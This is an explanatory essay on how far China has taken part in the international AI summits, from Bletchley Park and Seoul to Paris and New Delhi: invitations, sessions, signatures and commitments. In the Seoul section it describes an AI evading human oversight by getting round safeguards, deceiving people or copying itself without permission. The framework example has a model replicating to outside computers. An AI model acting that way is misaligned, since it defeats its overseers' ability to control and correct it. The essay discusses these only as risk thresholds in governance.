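# China and the AI Safety Summits: Partial Participation and the Governance of Frontier AI

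## The AI summits and what it means to take part in them

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, their risks and, increasingly, their uses. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva is next, in June 2027. Every host so far has invited China, which together with the United States controls roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) in Fortune. It is hard to say how much China's presence has amounted to, because that depends on what counts as taking part.

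Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at the first summit used a slightly wider definition in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which also counts narrower systems whose harmful capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The category has no fixed threshold of size or skill, so a model drops out once stronger ones appear, although it can still do any damage it could do when it was released.

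Governments met in 2023 because they worried that someone might misuse a frontier AI model on purpose, or that its developers might fail to keep it under control. The signatories at Bletchley were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and conceded that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They also held that many of the risks are international by nature. For example, an attacker in one country could use a model trained in another against a hospital in a third. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the purpose of the meeting was to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI".

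Around the same time, the UK launched what ministers told Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (several have since dropped "safety" from their names). They give governments their own evidence about a model, so governments don't have to depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Ministers also announced a "State of the Science" report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks.

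| Host | Date | Main text | Did the host invite China? | Did China endorse the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea (Seoul), with the UK as co-chair | May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Yes | No |
| France (Paris) | February 2025 | Statement of the AI Action Summit | Yes | Yes |
| India (New Delhi) | February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Yes | Yes |
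| Switzerland (Geneva) | 21–22 June 2027 | To come | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | To come | – | – |

No host has excluded China from the series. The UK government (2023) named China alongside the United States in the opening line of its press release on the Bletchley Declaration. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that China also attended the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but signed again in Paris. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that more than 60 countries endorsed the Paris text, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. China and the United States have each signed at three of the four summits, though hardly anyone would infer from this that the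 two have had equal weight in the series.

The dispute is about which parts of the summits China could enter and how much its participation mattered. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union in that group, but not China, along with industry leaders from firms such as OpenAI and Google. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the series as having two tracks, a larger one that includes China and a smaller one for allies of the United States. It also calls China's participation high-level and productive. Both judgements can be right, because China could take part productively in the larger track while being absent from the smaller one.

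### Six stages of participation

One can take participation apart into six stages and put a question to each.

1. Setting the agenda: did the state help to choose the subjects before the host fixed the programme?
2. Getting an invitation: did the host ask the state to come, and to which sessions?
3. Being in the room: did its delegates sit in the session where governments dealt with the matter?
4. Shaping and signing the text: did it change any of the wording, and did it put its name to the result?
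5. Joining the technical work that follows: do its experts take part in the tests and see the findings?
6. Carrying out the agreement: have the state and its companies done at home what the text says?

Meaningful participation requires something from both ends of this list. A participant must influence the agenda and the text, have access to the meetings and evidence that matter, and have duties that it carries out. Having a seat and a flag at the table satisfies only the second and third questions.

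Hosts have had most of the influence over the summit agenda so far. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* links each summit's theme to its host: existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. China has not hosted a summit, so it has had to rely on persuasion. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo whose thirty authors include researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, proposes that a core group of leading AI countries set the agenda for talks on advanced AI (its near-equivalent of frontier AI), choose the hosts and be eligible to host. A second track on the public benefits of AI would stay open to many more countries.

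The possible criteria for the core group include national AI capabilities and jurisdiction over companies that build state-of-the-art systems, and China would seem to qualify on both. But the memo also mentions regulatory frameworks and leaves the final list of criteria open, so whoever writes that list would in effect decide whether China is in the core group.

An invitation to a summit may cover only some of its sessions. A summit can have a leaders' session for heads of state and government and a separate ministerial session, and the two can have different guest lists and produce different texts. A government can therefore truthfully say that it invited China to a summit even if no Chinese delegate attended the session that settled a particular question.

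Attending a summit and signing its declaration are also separate acts. New Zealand is not among the countries represented at Bletchley Park, but it joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the other governments had settled the wording. Its signature counts as much as any other, though it had no part in the discussions at the summit. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit but declined to sign. A refusal may even indicate influence, if the other governments had first tried to meet the objection, but the list of signatories alone does not show whether they did.

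The technical work that follows a summit probably matters more than any paragraph in its declaration. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the international network of AI safety institutes as arguably the main concrete coordination effort to come out of the summits. China is not a member of that network.

Suppose a state called Meridia attends every session of a summit and signs a declaration promising cooperation on safety. Four months later, the safety institutes of several other signatories test a new model and find that it can break into a type of control software that power companies use. They share the finding only among themselves. Meridia is not in their network, so its grid operator, which uses the same software, keeps running it until the developer publishes the problem or an attacker exploits it. Meridia passes the tests for invitation, presence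 and signature but still does not receive the warning. It can hardly carry out its side of the agreement either, because it does not know about the weakness.

Suppose instead that Meridia builds and tests its own frontier models but doesn't share the results. The other signatories then know as little about Meridia's models as Meridia knows about theirs. Joining the network would not be enough to fix this, because Meridia would also have to share information about its models. This case is more relevant to China, which is itself a large developer.

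### Declarations, company commitments and treaties

Whether a state has carried out an agreement depends on what the agreement calls for, and the summit texts call for quite different kinds of things.

A political declaration records governments' shared views and intentions but has no legal force. In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories "resolve" to cooperate, support scientific research on frontier AI safety and keep talking. They promise to act "as appropriate" and accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. The text sets no deadline for any domestic measure and provides for no inspection. The New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted, is also nonbinding, and Nolan found its operational details thin. A government that ignores such a declaration faces little sanction beyond some loss of credibility, since others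 can quote its own words back at it.

In Seoul, developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta voluntarily committed to write and apply safety frameworks, which are internal rules to keep the risks from their frontier systems at a tolerable level. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI joined them. Zhipu AI thus took on a fairly specific task at a summit whose declaration the Chinese government did not sign. Its commitment did not bind Beijing, but still applied to the company without Beijing's signature.

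The companies that signed up in New Delhi made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Both may be useful, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that dangers such as loss of control were discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome. Velasco and colleagues argue, however, that the earlier summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies and gave the European Union material for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. If they are right, voluntary commitments can gain force later, when regulators build on them.

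Under international law, a treaty binds the states that consent to it. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which aimed to stop the production and import of substances that deplete the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of its success to a clearly defined scope. The AI summits have produced no treaty. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan he hoped the commitments from the New Delhi summit would begin a process leading to binding agreements. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight in his address at the same summit.

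For these reasons, the last column in the table is weaker evidence. Signing at Bletchley placed no enforceable duty on China or any other signatory. Finding out whether a government has acted on its words requires looking at its domestic rules and its companies' conduct.

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened a meeting outside the summit series. It ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers jointly promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Call cites the Seoul company commitments as part of its groundwork. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports about fifty participants, including leaders of eight other countries and the US Treasury secretary. Its description of the attendees does not mention China.

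Six states signed the Call, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the talks but are not listed as signatories. The Call remains open to new signatories, and those who sign agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common public repository. That would be of limited help to a state in Meridia's position, because testers would probably withhold a finding that a model can break into power-grid software.

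### The plans for Geneva

The next summit in the main series will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the event. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political outcomes.

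Some of these arrangements affect what China could do there. The Swiss government has set the broad priorities itself, as earlier hosts did, but it also plans a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These offer a chance to influence the agenda well before the summit opens. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* reports that the minister, Albert Rösti, said the participation of everyone, including developing countries, will be one of Switzerland's themes. The summit will also run back-to-back with AI for Good, the annual conference of the International Telecommunication Union, according to NDTV (2026). China belongs to the Union, a United Nations agency, so Chinese officials will have reason to be in the city anyway.

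The format of the 2027 Geneva summit may change more than its theme. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that Switzerland will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, in order to limit costs. There would then be no leaders' session that could leave China out, but the host could still convene a small group of ministers or safety institutes without it.

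After Geneva, the series moves to the United Arab Emirates in 2028. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in New Delhi that his country looked forward to working with the Emirates, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Velasco and colleagues recommend going further and having three consecutive hosts plan together, so that the agenda depends less on whichever government holds the chair.

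## Bletchley Park and Seoul: which meetings China entered and what it signed

### The dispute over inviting China

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, originally said that the first AI summit would be open to "like-minded" countries, but by 19 September 2023 his government had invited China. According to LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023), the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that Britain could not protect its public from AI's dangers if it left out one of the leading countries in the field. When asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman did not answer directly. He called China an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said that it was right to engage with it only where this served the British public.

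In mid-September, after inviting China, British officials were still working out with Beijing how much of the summit it could attend. According to The Guardian's *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns* (2023), they were considering admitting Chinese officials on only the first of the two days, partly for fear of espionage. Police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier that year on suspicion of spying for China (he maintained his innocence), but the newspaper's sources did not cite the arrest as the direct cause.

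Chinese state media objected to this arrangement well before the summit. China Daily's editorial *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) called it "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to wait while like-minded countries made the decisions. The newspaper blamed American objections, for which it offered no evidence, and asked Britain to treat China as a full participant.

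There was a reasonable case for a split format. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, records disagreement among its contributors over whether China should attend. A Chinese delegation might make other states less keen to take part, increase discord, and prevent some subjects from being discussed freely. The contributors thought smaller side meetings would reduce these problems but not remove them. Britain ended up with a similar format.

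On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him and asked him to withdraw China's invitation. According to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she argued that Beijing treats AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and that no reasonable person expected it to keep to an agreement of this kind. She also cited the 2020 order by Oliver Dowden, who had since become deputy prime minister, to remove all equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. In that passage, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she argued that the same concerns should have decided the guest list for Bletchley Park.

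Sunak answered in a speech the same day, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He and Truss were to some extent arguing about different things. Truss asked whether China would keep its word, whereas Sunak wanted China to acknowledge the risks in public, which requires much less trust. Her objection would have been stronger against an agreement to exchange sensitive test results than against a declaration with no enforceable duties.

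Beijing had accepted its invitation, but Sunak could not promise with "100% certainty" that China would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. The think tank Chatham House suggested in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) that Beijing was keeping open the option of a late withdrawal, particularly because the United States had just tightened its controls on the sale of advanced AI chips. Several G7 leaders were expected to stay away, which made China's attendance more valuable to the UK as host.

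### Day one: the Bletchley Declaration

China attended the Bletchley Park summit. On 1 November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening plenary with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. The delegates then divided up for two rounds of discussions, according to the official programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The first round covered four kinds of risk: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of using frontier AI across society. The second covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do about these risks.

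The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names other Chinese participants besides Wu: the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The first day's open discussions thus gave Chinese companies and researchers a chance to compare views with their Western counterparts.

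In his speech, Wu called for cooperation on AI safety, and his delegation asked for developing countries to have more say in global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports two sharper points noticed by Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security. Wu defended the open release of models, which lets anyone download them. He also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as an allusion to American chip restrictions.

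Neither point appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration does include a passage on closing the digital divide and helping developing countries build their own capacity, which matches what the Chinese delegation asked for. But Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria also signed, and they had at least as much reason to want it. Without the drafts, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which words, if any, China proposed.

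The Declaration commits its signatories to identify the AI safety risks that concern all of them and build scientific evidence about these risks. It also commits each government to develop domestic policies in proportion to the risks. These include more transparency from frontier AI companies, ways to measure what a model can do, tools for safety testing, and public bodies with the skills to use them. The signatories also looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

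The language on developers is firmer but no more binding. The signatories say that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems and should test them. They encourage the companies to publish their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. A government could sign all this without changing any law, which probably helps explain how China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine could all sign it.

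Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, treated China's signature as a vindication. He said some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him he would never get an agreement with it, and added, "Both were wrong." The signature did prove the second group wrong. But Truss had predicted that China would not honour what it signed, and it was too early to tell one day after the signing.

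### Day two: two sets of meetings

On 2 November the summit split into two parallel meetings. According to the programme, Sunak would lead a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, would bring her international counterparts together again "to agree next steps". Much of the confusion about China's attendance comes from treating the two as a single meeting.

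Sunak planned two sessions. The first was to cover international priorities for the next five years. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) lists the participants he expected there: the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video. The list does not include China. The heads of the large AI companies were to join the second session, where the agenda included testing new models.

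Less is known about the ministers' discussions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three from that day, chaired by Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly. Two of them were on the next steps for collaboration. The summary lists the chairs but not the participants.

Journalists noticed that Wu was missing from the handshakes and the group photograph. That day, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for the news agency Reuters that the second day's talks did not include Chinese representatives. China's science ministry contradicted this the next day, saying that Wu had been present on the Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry referred questions about his absence from the public events to the British organisers, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries' participation.

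Both accounts can be right if Wu was with the ministers and not with Sunak's group. The headline about a leaders' meeting suggests otherwise, but the Reuters report describes the event that China claimed to have attended as ministerial. Two UK government documents also suggest that Wu was with the ministers. In the government's summary as chair of the summit, digital ministers commit to working together on the "State of the Science" report, Yoshua Bengio's review of the evidence. A statement of the same date, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), lists China among the countries that agreed to support the review.

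That statement lists the countries represented at Bletchley Park over the two days, so it proves that China supported the review but not that Wu was in any particular room. The list includes Mexico, which the list under the Declaration does not, so it is at least not a copy. Wu probably attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, but there is no good evidence that he sat in either of Sunak's sessions.

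### Why China was not in the testing agreement

Which group Wu sat in matters because Sunak's group produced the more practical result. Sunak said in his speech that, until then, only the companies that made new models had tested their safety. The participants agreed that governments should take part in this testing, both before and after a model's release.

Under the agreement, each government ensures that outside testers examine the frontier models developed in its own country, especially for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. It works with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities" where useful. The governments plan to share the results, when safe, with other countries where the model will be used. They also plan to exchange staff and develop common testing methods. The companies agreed to let independent testers evaluate their next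 models. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent is among the companies listed in the UK government's statement of the agreement, although both were on the summit's attendee list.

The agreement refers to the countries where a model will be deployed, so it does not strictly limit the sharing of results to participants, and a state in Meridia's position might still receive a warning. The participants also said they would look to extend their cooperation to more countries. But a government outside the group would rely on the goodwill of those inside it.

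Reuters reported three explanations for China's absence. The first is that Britain deliberately kept it out. Dowden told Bloomberg TV on the first day of the summit that some sessions were for "like-minded" governments and that China's presence in them might be out of place. The second is that Wu was junior in diplomatic rank to the others in the group, which included the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. The third is that China itself did not back the agreement.

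The evidence is strongest that Britain deliberately limited China's participation. The Guardian had described such a plan six weeks earlier, and Dowden then publicly gave the reason for it. Sandle and colleagues report that Sunak was asked why China had not been invited to discuss the testing of models. He did not dispute the premise, and said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, in keeping with a policy of engaging where possible while protecting Britain against risks.

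Rank could explain Wu's absence from the photograph, because heads of government do not usually pose with vice ministers, but it is a poor explanation for China's missing signature. Wu's rank had not stopped China from endorsing the Declaration the day before, and the British chair's summary describes the participants in the testing talks as "world leaders and their deputies". The format may also partly explain his rank, since Beijing had less reason to send anyone more senior if it expected to be shut out of the leaders' meeting. Downing Street had left each government to choose its own representative and would not say whether it had invited President Xi Jinping.

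China may also have refused to sign the testing proposal. Reuters reported that China's science ministry declined to say why the country had not agreed to it, and the question implies that Beijing had the chance to agree. British officials could have shown Beijing the text in advance and learned that it would not sign. But no published account describes such an offer, and Sunak's answer suggests that China was not invited to the discussion. Britain would probably have kept the group small whatever Beijing thought of the text.

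### Seoul: a leaders' session without China

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and kept the division. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the hosts used the same guest list as at Bletchley Park and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. This also supports the view that the arrangement at Bletchley was deliberate.

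Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day. Ten countries and the European Union signed the resulting Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. These were the same governments that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park.

The leaders, who met without China, declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity belong together in AI governance, and they backed the G7's code of conduct for developers. They also pledged to "protect and promote democratic values". The Bletchley Declaration does not mention democracy, perhaps because China signed it.

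They also adopted an annex on the science of AI safety, which had larger practical consequences. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full text. The annex cites the Bletchley testing agreement as a starting point and lists joint steps the signatories may take, such as sharing information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitoring safety incidents, and building evaluations. It ends with an ambition to create an international network "among key partners", which became the network of AI safety institutes that China has not joined. China's absence from the network thus traces back to the guest list for a video call in May 2024, and ultimately to the guest list for Sunak's small group.

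The hosts did not invite China to the session that adopted the Seoul Declaration. Saying only that China "did not sign" is therefore accurate but misleading, because it suggests that China read the text and rejected it.

### The Ministerial Statement and severe risks

China clearly took part in the ministers' meeting, held in person in Seoul on 22 May. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that China sent representatives from government, civil society, academia and leading companies, and that it joined the day's discussions on AI safety. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent among the participants.

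The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, but not on how to tell when a particular model had become dangerous enough to require action. To address this, governments planned in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them.

They singled out two capabilities. A model could give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups that want to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without human permission. To judge how serious a risk is, governments may consider what the model can do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people are likely to use or misuse it, and what larger system it will be part of.

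The qualification about measures to reduce the risk is important because a chatbot may refuse every question about nerve agents and still have the relevant knowledge, which someone could extract by breaking its safeguards. Testers therefore need to test what the model can do without its safeguards, and then check separately whether the safeguards are good enough. Two governments that disagree on either point could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

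The ministers set no thresholds in Seoul, but they planned to work on them with companies, researchers and civil society, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also acknowledged a growing role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries. The language is still cautious, but it goes further than the Bletchley Declaration because it gives the signatories a definite task and an approximate date.

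Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul ministerial statement, but China did not. The UK government's announcement names every signatory, and China is not among them. The same twenty-seven countries appear in the statement's opening paragraph, as published by the Australian government. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), also noted at the time that the signatories did not include China. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* mistakenly reports that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement.

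The UK's list of participants in Seoul names twenty governments, and all of them except China signed the Ministerial Statement. Eight countries not on the list also signed, including Kenya, Mexico and New Zealand, so either the list is incomplete or governments could sign without attending. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, also did not sign in Seoul, but unlike China, neither is listed as a participant. The European Union, to which Ireland belongs, did sign.

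Neither the British announcement nor the published texts give a reason for China's decision. Freshfields observed that the signatories of most of the Seoul statements were generally Western-allied democracies. That description fits the leaders' Declaration well, but not the ministers' text. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda signed the ministers' text, and it does not mention democratic values, so a Chinese signature would not have looked out of place on it.

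The Statement's origins may have been a greater obstacle. The ministers presented it as a way to put into practice the priorities that leaders had discussed on the first day, without China. By signing, Beijing would have agreed to carry out a programme that others had drawn up. Beijing may also have disliked the paragraphs on outside evaluation or the prominent role for AI safety institutes, though governments could use "other relevant institutions" instead. Without a statement from Beijing, these explanations remain conjecture.

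### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and Zhipu AI

In Seoul on 21 May, sixteen companies based in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024) reports that the sixteen included Zhipu AI and Samsung.

According to Freshfields, each company promised to follow current good practice on safety, including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and working towards sharing information. Each also promised to assign staff and resources to safety and to be open about how it was carrying out the commitments. Above all, each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable.

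The framework is supposed to affect what the company does. For example, a company might decide that it will not tolerate a model that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there without permission. If a new model does this in three out of twenty test attempts, the company has to add safeguards and test again. If the safeguards cannot bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

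These promises were connected to the ministers' work. Donelan explained in the UK government's announcement that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on defining when risks become severe. A government could eventually compare a company's limit with the common one and object if the company's was too lenient. In May 2024, however, only the companies had committed to setting a limit by a certain date, and each could choose its own.

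Critics pointed out that the commitments were voluntary. Freshfields replied that voluntary commitments have long been a normal tool for governing new technologies. It considered the participation of both Chinese and American companies particularly significant because the two countries have strong AI industries and regulate them differently. If only American companies had signed, they would have had a reason to complain that careful developers were losing ground to Chinese competitors. Zhipu AI's signature weakened that complaint but could not remove it.

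The signature was also valuable because outsiders could verify Zhipu's promise more easily than the Chinese government's. Zhipu had undertaken to publish a document with thresholds in it, and anyone can check whether a company has done that. The Chinese government had endorsed general principles at Bletchley Park, and it is hard to say what would breach them.

Zhipu did not speak for other Chinese companies, however. Tencent is on the UK's list of participants in Seoul, while Zhipu is not, so taking part in the summit and accepting the commitments were separate decisions for companies too. A Chinese company would probably not have signed such a text against its government's wishes, but that is well short of official support. The US government later restricted Zhipu's access to American technology even though it had signed.

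### The two summits stage by stage

| Stage | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | No public sign of Chinese influence; Britain published its objectives on 4 September, while China's role was still under discussion | No public sign of Chinese influence; ministers took up priorities from a leaders' session without China |
| Getting an invitation | Yes for day one; apparently only for the ministers' meeting on day two | Yes for the ministerial session, not for the leaders' session |
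| Being in the room | Yes on day one; probably with the ministers on day two | Yes, in person, with the ministers |
| Shaping and signing the text | Signed the Declaration, with unknown influence on its wording; not part of the testing agreement | Signed neither the Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement |
| Joining the technical work | Supported the "State of the Science" report; outside the plans for joint testing | Outside the plans for a network of institutes and for common thresholds |
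| Carrying out the agreement | Broad promises that are hard to check | No new duties for the government; specific ones for Zhipu AI |

China participated most in the parts of the Bletchley Park summit that required the least trust, such as a statement of principles and a review of published research. It was not in the group of governments that discussed access to models and test results. One can defend this restriction as a security precaution, since findings about how to misuse a model could help someone do so. But the same restriction also kept China out of the leaders' discussion of priorities in Seoul, which carried much less risk of exposing secrets.

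The Ministerial Statement is therefore better evidence of Chinese reluctance than the other two texts China did not sign. The hosts' choice of guests is enough to explain why China's signature is missing from the testing agreement and the Seoul Declaration, but China discussed the Ministerial Statement at the meeting and apparently could have signed it. A host that wanted China to sign would probably have had to involve Beijing earlier, while the priorities were still open.

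## Paris and New Delhi: wider membership and weaker commitments

### Paris: China signs, the United States and Britain refuse

France and India co-chaired the third AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China sent Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier in charge of industrial policies, according to Dang's *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*. He came as President Xi Jinping's special representative and far outranked Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister sent to Bletchley Park.

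Zhang posed with the heads of state and government in Paris, as Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) shows. Wu had been missing from the group photograph at Bletchley Park. Zhang also addressed the summit and met President Macron, who thanked Xi for sending a special representative. France received China's delegate among the leaders, which neither Britain nor South Korea had done. That month, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

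The French presidency published the outcome as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the signatories want to reduce digital divides, keep AI development transparent, safe, secure and trustworthy, and make AI sustainable. China, France and India signed. Business Standard counted 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, which probably explains the BBC's total of 60.

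Diplomats had largely settled the wording before the summit opened. The EU's member states voted to endorse it on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), so the speeches in Paris probably had little effect on it.

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted. The best guide to them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He wanted a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it" (Nextgov, *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025). DW reports that he also warned governments that buying cheap technology could mean chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master", presumably China.

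The United States may have had a more specific objection. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that it had questioned the references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Both adjectives remain in the statement's title.

A spokesperson explained Britain's decision to the BBC, saying that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about AI and national security. Five months later, a minister gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

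If the American and British governments meant what they said, they refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons, because Washington feared too much regulation and London found the text too vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell exactly what the British government disagreed with in the statement. China gave up little by signing, since the text created no enforceable duties, and its signature made it look more cooperative than the United States or even Britain, which had started the summit series.

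### New Delhi: the invitation to China

At the end of December 2025, S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, confirmed that India had formally invited China to the fourth summit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025) presented the invitation as a sign that tensions between the two countries were easing, although earlier hosts had also invited China.

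Zhu Rongsheng, a Chinese researcher interviewed in Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025), thought India wanted to raise its standing by bringing both leading AI powers to the same meeting. Pratik Mathur, the Indian consul general in Shanghai, presented China's acceptance as evidence of "growing positive momentum" between India and China, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*.

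### Was China "all but absent"?

The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that China was "all but absent", and noted that the summit fell in the same week as Chinese New Year. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, contrasts a limited Chinese presence with more visible American and allied delegations.

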